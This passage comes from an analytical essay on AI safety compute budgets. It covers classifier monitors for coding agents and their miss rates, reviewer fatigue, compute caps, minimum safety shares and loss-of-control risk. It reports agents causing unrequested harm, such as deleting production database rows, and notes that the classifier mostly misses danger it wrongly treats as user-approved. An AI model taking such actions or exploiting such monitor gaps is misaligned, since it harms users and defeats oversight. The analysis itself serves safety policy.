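which is an increase of 9.9%. The extra money could pay for AI control methods, or for a different model that developers have vetted more heavily. To find the critical actions, a developer could learn to recognise them, or it could redesign its processes so that they all happen in a few places. Companies already do the latter when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send requests. If this works, a safety method that costs 100 times as much as normal operation may be worth developing even though nobody could afford to use it everywhere.

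Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions by risk in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information run unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. A classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on most other actions, then reasons step by step about the ones it flags. In tests, the quick check alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the reasoning step added, the system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

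The next table applies these error rates to Gooen's proposal, on the assumptions that 0.1% of tasks are critical and account for 90% of the expected harm, and that the high-compute treatment prevents 95% of the harm from any task that gets it. The figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's classifier is used to select what to block, not which tasks should get high-compute treatment.

| Sorting method | Critical tasks missed | Ordinary tasks treated as critical | Added compute | Harm prevented |
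|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 9.9% | 85.5% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 17% | 0.4% | 48% | 71.0% |
| Quick check only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 850% | 80.7% |

Ordinary tasks are 999 times as common as critical ones, so even a 0.4% false-alarm rate makes the proposal use almost five times as much computation. Missed tasks may be easier to find than the 17% miss rate suggests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A sorter that only had to detect danger could leave consent to the review that uses more computation.

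People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 actions by coding agents and reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cursor, a coding-tool company, found that its classifier sometimes gave different verdicts on the same case. The company usually traced this to a vague policy or prompt, which it could tighten.

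A developer can also make a mistake on a much larger scale when sorting work by risk. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation, outside the work that OpenAI had considered riskiest. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for that evaluation.

### When small actions add up

Concentrating spending on critical tasks works less well if harm comes from many ordinary actions. If the critical 0.1% of tasks accounted for only 20% of the expected harm, preventing all of that harm would still leave the other 80%. Gooen doesn't expect harm to be this spread out if developers make a decent effort to contain critical work.

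Only 0.8% of tool calls by Anthropic's customers appeared irreversible, which offers some support for concentrating safety computation on a small share of calls. But using 100 times the normal computation for all of those calls would add 79% to the total, not 9.9%. Anthropic also judged the calls one at a time, so the data could miss harmful sequences of calls. And because it left out kinds of task that only a few customers perform, the data could miss rare, dangerous uses.

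Errors can also spread when later actions rely on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for human review. If *a* is the fraction of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

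Without spreading, *β* is 0 and the best policy is to review everything if *h* is greater than *c* and nothing if it is smaller. With spreading, some review is worthwhile even when each action seems too harmless to justify it. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, the best policy is to review more than nine actions in ten. A developer whose agents build on each other's work should therefore still check some ordinary tasks.

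Sorting also takes compute, because the sorter has to process every action. If it used 5% as much compute as the work, Gooen's 9.9% would become 14.9%. Fixed rules and probes can sort actions with very little compute, as in the cascades described earlier. Redesigning a company's processes takes little compute but a lot of engineers' time, and it may make everyday work less convenient.

### Where human attention should go

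Human attention is even scarcer than computation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because a tired reviewer starts approving everything.

A large experiment supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, but this less easily explains the decline during a session.

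Anthropic still advises that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Automated checks can make this easier by removing most of the routine requests, so people have time to examine the few that remain.

### Redwood's model of a developer's choices

The marginal rule requires measuring safety and everything a developer gives up for it in the same unit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* instead describes a developer willing to sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Such a developer can make its systems safer with better safety technology, which gives more protection for the same sacrifice, or with a larger safety budget, which means accepting a larger sacrifice. For example, a monitor that needs half as much compute is better technology, while running the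 old monitor on twice as much work is a larger budget.

Redwood first applied the model to what it calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks seriously but can't slow down as much as it would like, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. This developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of progress it gives up.

Greater capability can enlarge this developer's safety budget. If each further gain in the speed of progress is worth less than the last, a more powerful developer loses less by giving up some speed. Suppose each doubling of compute for capability work is equally valuable. Giving up 10 units of compute out of 100 then loses about ten times as much value as giving up 10 out of 1,000, so safety checks that previously took too much compute to justify become worthwhile.

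This argument supports a larger safety budget, but not necessarily a larger share of total compute. Suppose that doubling safety spending halves the harm, the stakes stay the same, and safety is a small part of the total. A developer with ten times the compute should then spend only about 3.2 times as much on safety. Redwood adds that the effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

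The model can also apply to a developer that cares less about the risks than its safety-minded employees. If those employees can threaten to leave, the developer may accept safety measures up to some total budget and let them choose which ones. They will pick the measures that give the most protection within that budget, so better safety technology or a larger budget would increase protection.

It fails when the pressure comes from people who care about other things or can't judge what works. A company that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them. It could then keep a promise to spend 10% of its compute on safety by running highly visible checks that prevent little harm. For these situations, Redwood recommends asking for specific measures, chosen partly by how easy they are to verify and how likely the company is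 to accept them.

A larger safety budget isn't always better. If a developer already weighs the harm its own AI might cause against the harm it could prevent by staying ahead, spending beyond the best point increases the total risk. The case for larger budgets assumes that developers currently give safety too little weight or leave out harm to other people.

### What a developer would have to measure

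To apply the marginal rule, a developer would need to estimate:

- how often each kind of task would cause harm without checks, and how much damage it would do
- how much of that harm an additional unit of checking prevents
- the full cost of checking, including delays, false alarms and lost usefulness
- how often the sorter misses critical tasks or flags ordinary ones
- how far errors spread into later work.

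The sorter's false alarms are easier to measure than its misses, because ordinary actions are plentiful. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real dangerous ones, because it could collect those only when its agent attempted something dangerous. With so few cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

Catastrophes are rarer still. If a developer has observed 100 million tasks without one, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100 million, at 95% confidence. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected harm per task could be anything from almost nothing to $30. Spending 10 cents per task on a check could therefore be a waste of money or far too little. The record also becomes less useful when the developer releases a more capable model, which may fail in new ways or do more damage.

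Less serious incidents provide more data. In August, Anthropic reported rating the harm in flagged coding sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. To expect the same pattern in company-wide disasters, we would also have to assume that they have similar causes to incidents such as deleted rows.

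Developers can generate evidence by planting dangerous actions, but the results depend on how realistic those actions are. Auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data, about a third of its miss rate on real dangerous actions. The two sets contained different kinds of behaviour, so neither rate is a substitute for the other.

Despite these problems, planted tests can help a developer choose a budget when the stakes are hard to estimate. The developer can run the same checker with one, two, four and eight times the compute and measure how quickly the misses fall. Suppose its estimate of the stakes could be wrong by a factor of 100. If each fixed addition to the budget halves the misses, as in the $6.1 million example, the best budget changes by about a factor of two. If halving the misses instead requires doubling the budget, the best budget changes by a factor of ten, and a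 better estimate of the stakes becomes much more valuable.

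## Will developers pay, and should a minimum be required?

A developer may know how much safety reasoning is worthwhile and still not pay for it. If it runs expensive checks and delays its models, a rival that does neither can take its customers. The rival's less careful system then does more of the world's work, so the developer's checks and delays do little to improve overall safety.

Developers are under strong financial pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, which they can justify only by continuing to improve their models. Their customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can cost less to run.

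Monitoring alone may put a developer at a fairly small disadvantage. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 20% overhead on that work would have added less than 7% to total compute spending. Each answer would still cost 20% more, which matters if rivals compete on price. Delaying releases can hurt more, because if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that holds back its models for that long offers customers models with half the time horizon of its rivals' models.

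### Why a developer might pay anyway

Customers will pay for checks that protect them. Suppose an agent's tasks cost $1 each, and one task in 10,000 destroys $10,000 worth of the customer's data. The expected loss is $1 per task, so a check that costs 20 cents and prevents half of that loss is worth buying. But if the agent harms another company, the customer loses nothing and has no reason to pay for the check. Demand for reliability therefore does more to fund checks against accidents than checks against misuse or loss of control.

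Amodei argues that competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real". His strategy works best for a leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

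Legal liability can make a developer pay for harm to other people, but only up to what the company is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Developers could also agree to act together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to AI's abilities, with safeguards required before each step up. Such an agreement would set conditions for progress but not how much anyone spends. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to monitoring their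 models and having independent auditors assess their controls, but it also sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### When cheaper compute reduces safety

Competition also affects what developers do when compute gets cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. Safety may become more expensive as performance rises.

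A simplified version shows why the effect of a price change can go either way. Suppose performance is proportional to the compute a company spends on it, and

protection = safety compute / performance^θ

where θ measures how quickly better performance makes safety harder. If the price of compute halves and the company buys twice as much for both purposes, protection changes by a factor of 2/2^θ. It rises by 41% if θ is 0.5, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls by 29% if θ is 1.5.

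In the full model, companies choose how to divide their spending between safety and performance. When the companies are identical, cheaper compute increases safety only if raising both kinds of spending equally improves safety more than performance. Otherwise, more expensive compute makes them safer. The claim that safety needs a rising share of compute corresponds to a θ above 1 in the simplified version. People who accept that claim have reason to worry about falling compute prices, because competing developers may not raise safety's share enough on their own.

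A modest subsidy for a safety-conscious company can also increase the total risk. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that a company with an overwhelming lead can take more precautions, but a small lead may tempt its rivals to cut safety to catch up. The subsidy is more likely to help if the company's rival thinks there is almost no danger and so would take large risks anyway. Jensen thinks a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than just changing prices. These results come from a theoretical model and depend on its assumptions, so they don't predict what a particular subsidy would do.

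### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites sources who said the team never received the promised computing resources. According to Quartz's summary of Kahn's report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary on daily.dev.

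Many people took the pledge to mean 20% of all OpenAI's compute, which would have been a much larger promise. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge, and its compute grows 2.5-fold each year. Over four years it uses 100 + 250 + 625 + 1,563 = 2,538 unit-years. A fifth of that is about 508 unit-years, but a fifth of the original 100 units running for four years is 80 unit-years, or about 3% of the total. The word "secured" in the pledge could also include chips that the company has ordered but not yet received.

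OpenAI's pledge covered four years but set no yearly amounts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was refusing the compute or postponing it. They also had to rely on unnamed sources to find out what the team received. A useful pledge would state which total it refers to and how much compute is due in each period, and an independent auditor would check the records.

### Disclosures, caps and minimums

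The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Dean, Larsen and Lifland belong to, has proposed several ways to slow AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggested that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for research that improves capabilities.

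Auditors would mainly check that companies had published the code and results, so that they wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research. A company could still use this compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best models and code out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore recommends starting the minimum at about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

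Dean and Larsen's November proposal combines audited disclosures with a cap on compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up stronger rules.

The next table shows how the invented company described earlier might move its compute:

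| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers and training on the data | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The classifiers' share of all compute nearly triples, but their overhead on serving customers stays at about a fifth. Most of the increase therefore comes from having more customer work to check. The cap also doesn't require a company to spend more on safety, since the company could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

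A cap or minimum works only if auditors can see all the compute. A company might follow the rules in its own data centres and do forbidden research elsewhere, or have another company generate training data for it. Lifland argues that even a rule requiring monitors depends on accounting for all compute, because a company could switch the monitors off on hidden machines. Dean and Larsen want companies to make their disclosures in the safety frameworks they file under the California law SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements.

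Slowing research can also create a new danger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises a related plan from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause software progress but keep building up compute. If the agreement collapsed, the extra compute could make an intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic cap carries some of the same risk, because a company that had moved its chips from research to serving customers could move them back.

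### A proposal based on nuclear power

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum writer ptd (2026) suggests a minimum that depends on capability. Companies would commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The share would rise after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on the index.

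The 25% is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power. ptd cites sources suggesting that safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The capability level seems to come from comparing the damage caused by disasters. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3–6 billion for the worst AI attack so far. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint for the AI attack, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points, that is a rise of about 36 points, from 169 to 205.

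ptd calls the 5-point assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate". It relies on an earlier relationship between the index and the length of tasks AI can complete, and longer tasks needn't be proportionally more dangerous. The comparison with nuclear power has deeper problems. Capital costs pay for structures such as containment buildings, while safety reasoning is a running cost that recurs with every task. Regulators also require reactors to withstand specified accidents, and the safety share of the cost follows from meeting those requirements. Copying the percentage without the requirements gives no assurance of similar protection.

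ptd also considers 25% "obviously, not enough" so close to 210 points, the estimated level at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The proposal's main attraction is political, since companies might accept it and so set a precedent for stronger measures.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

If developers must devote a minimum share of compute to safety, they still have to decide which other work should shrink. Gan studies this decision for safety research, not for checks on live systems. In his model, a company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and at any point people might permanently lose control of it.

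If *H* is the total hazard over this period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−*H*)

An *H* of 1.39 gives 75%. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. If *s* is safety's share of compute, knowledge accumulates at a rate of

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

relative to the starting rate. Half the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster.

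Taking safety compute from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes the world to each stage of capability for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when the research is finished. If they could use the freed compute immediately, the delay would hurt them a lot, and taking the safety compute from them does less harm. But if much of the freed compute would sit idle, slowing research is the less harmful choice.

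Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Within that limit, taking compute from customers to give safety a constant 14.8% share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The probability drops further, to 51%, if safety starts with over a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the initial probability is 25%, a similar plan lowers it to 14%.

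These results follow from assumptions and aren't estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%, which means the model can't show that safety research works. Gan also assumed that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level. In a version where the danger continued, one rule with a constant safety share left a 99.25% probability of catastrophe.

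Whether the compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers also depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, slowing it costs less, even if customers could use all the compute this frees. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking compute from research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%.

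The advice to spend early applies to research because early findings protect all later work. A live check protects only the work it examines, so a developer can't run next year's checks in advance.

### Minimum spending or required results

A minimum share is fairly easy to audit, and a government can apply the same one to every company. But spending counts toward the requirement whether or not it prevents harm. Anthropic, for example, made its weapons classifiers more efficient and cut their overhead to roughly 1%. A company required to spend 20% on such checks would have had little reason to do this, and might have met the requirement by running unnecessary checks.

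Companies can also meet a minimum by relabeling existing work as safety research. A company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for safety research could reach a 25% minimum by relabeling projects that use 21% of its compute. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition of capability research that still works when companies try to exploit it. The simplest such definition would count everything a company does, but companies would then gain nothing by moving compute to safety.

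Some research improves both safety and capability, which makes it harder to set the right minimum. Gan tested rules that a regulator has to choose before knowing how well safety research works. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, the best fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with that knowledge when safety research didn't also advance capability. When it did, the gap reached 5.9 points in Gan's main case.

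An outcome standard would instead limit the risk. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors with the same access as employees could estimate each company's risk. It gives a limit of about 1% a month as an example. Companies could meet the limit with better monitors, a safer design or a slower release. They would also have a reason to be most careful late in development, when the danger is greatest. Spending a constant share of compute on safety gains most of the extra time earlier, when it is less valuable.

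But nobody can yet measure such risks precisely, and companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates. A government could also use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund research that may take years to pay off. Even a 1% risk is very high. If three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%, assuming their risks were independent.

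For live checks, a regulator could use a narrower standard that is easier to test. For example, it could require a monitor to catch 90% of planted attacks while blocking no more than 0.5% of ordinary actions. A company that met the standard with less compute could keep the savings. The auditor would have to keep changing the attacks so that companies couldn't prepare for a fixed set.

Safety research is harder to judge by results, because a failed experiment may still be valuable and a successful one may take years to matter. A minimum share makes more sense for this research, especially if companies have to publish what they do with it. Starting at 5% would limit waste while auditors learned whether the money was funding useful research.
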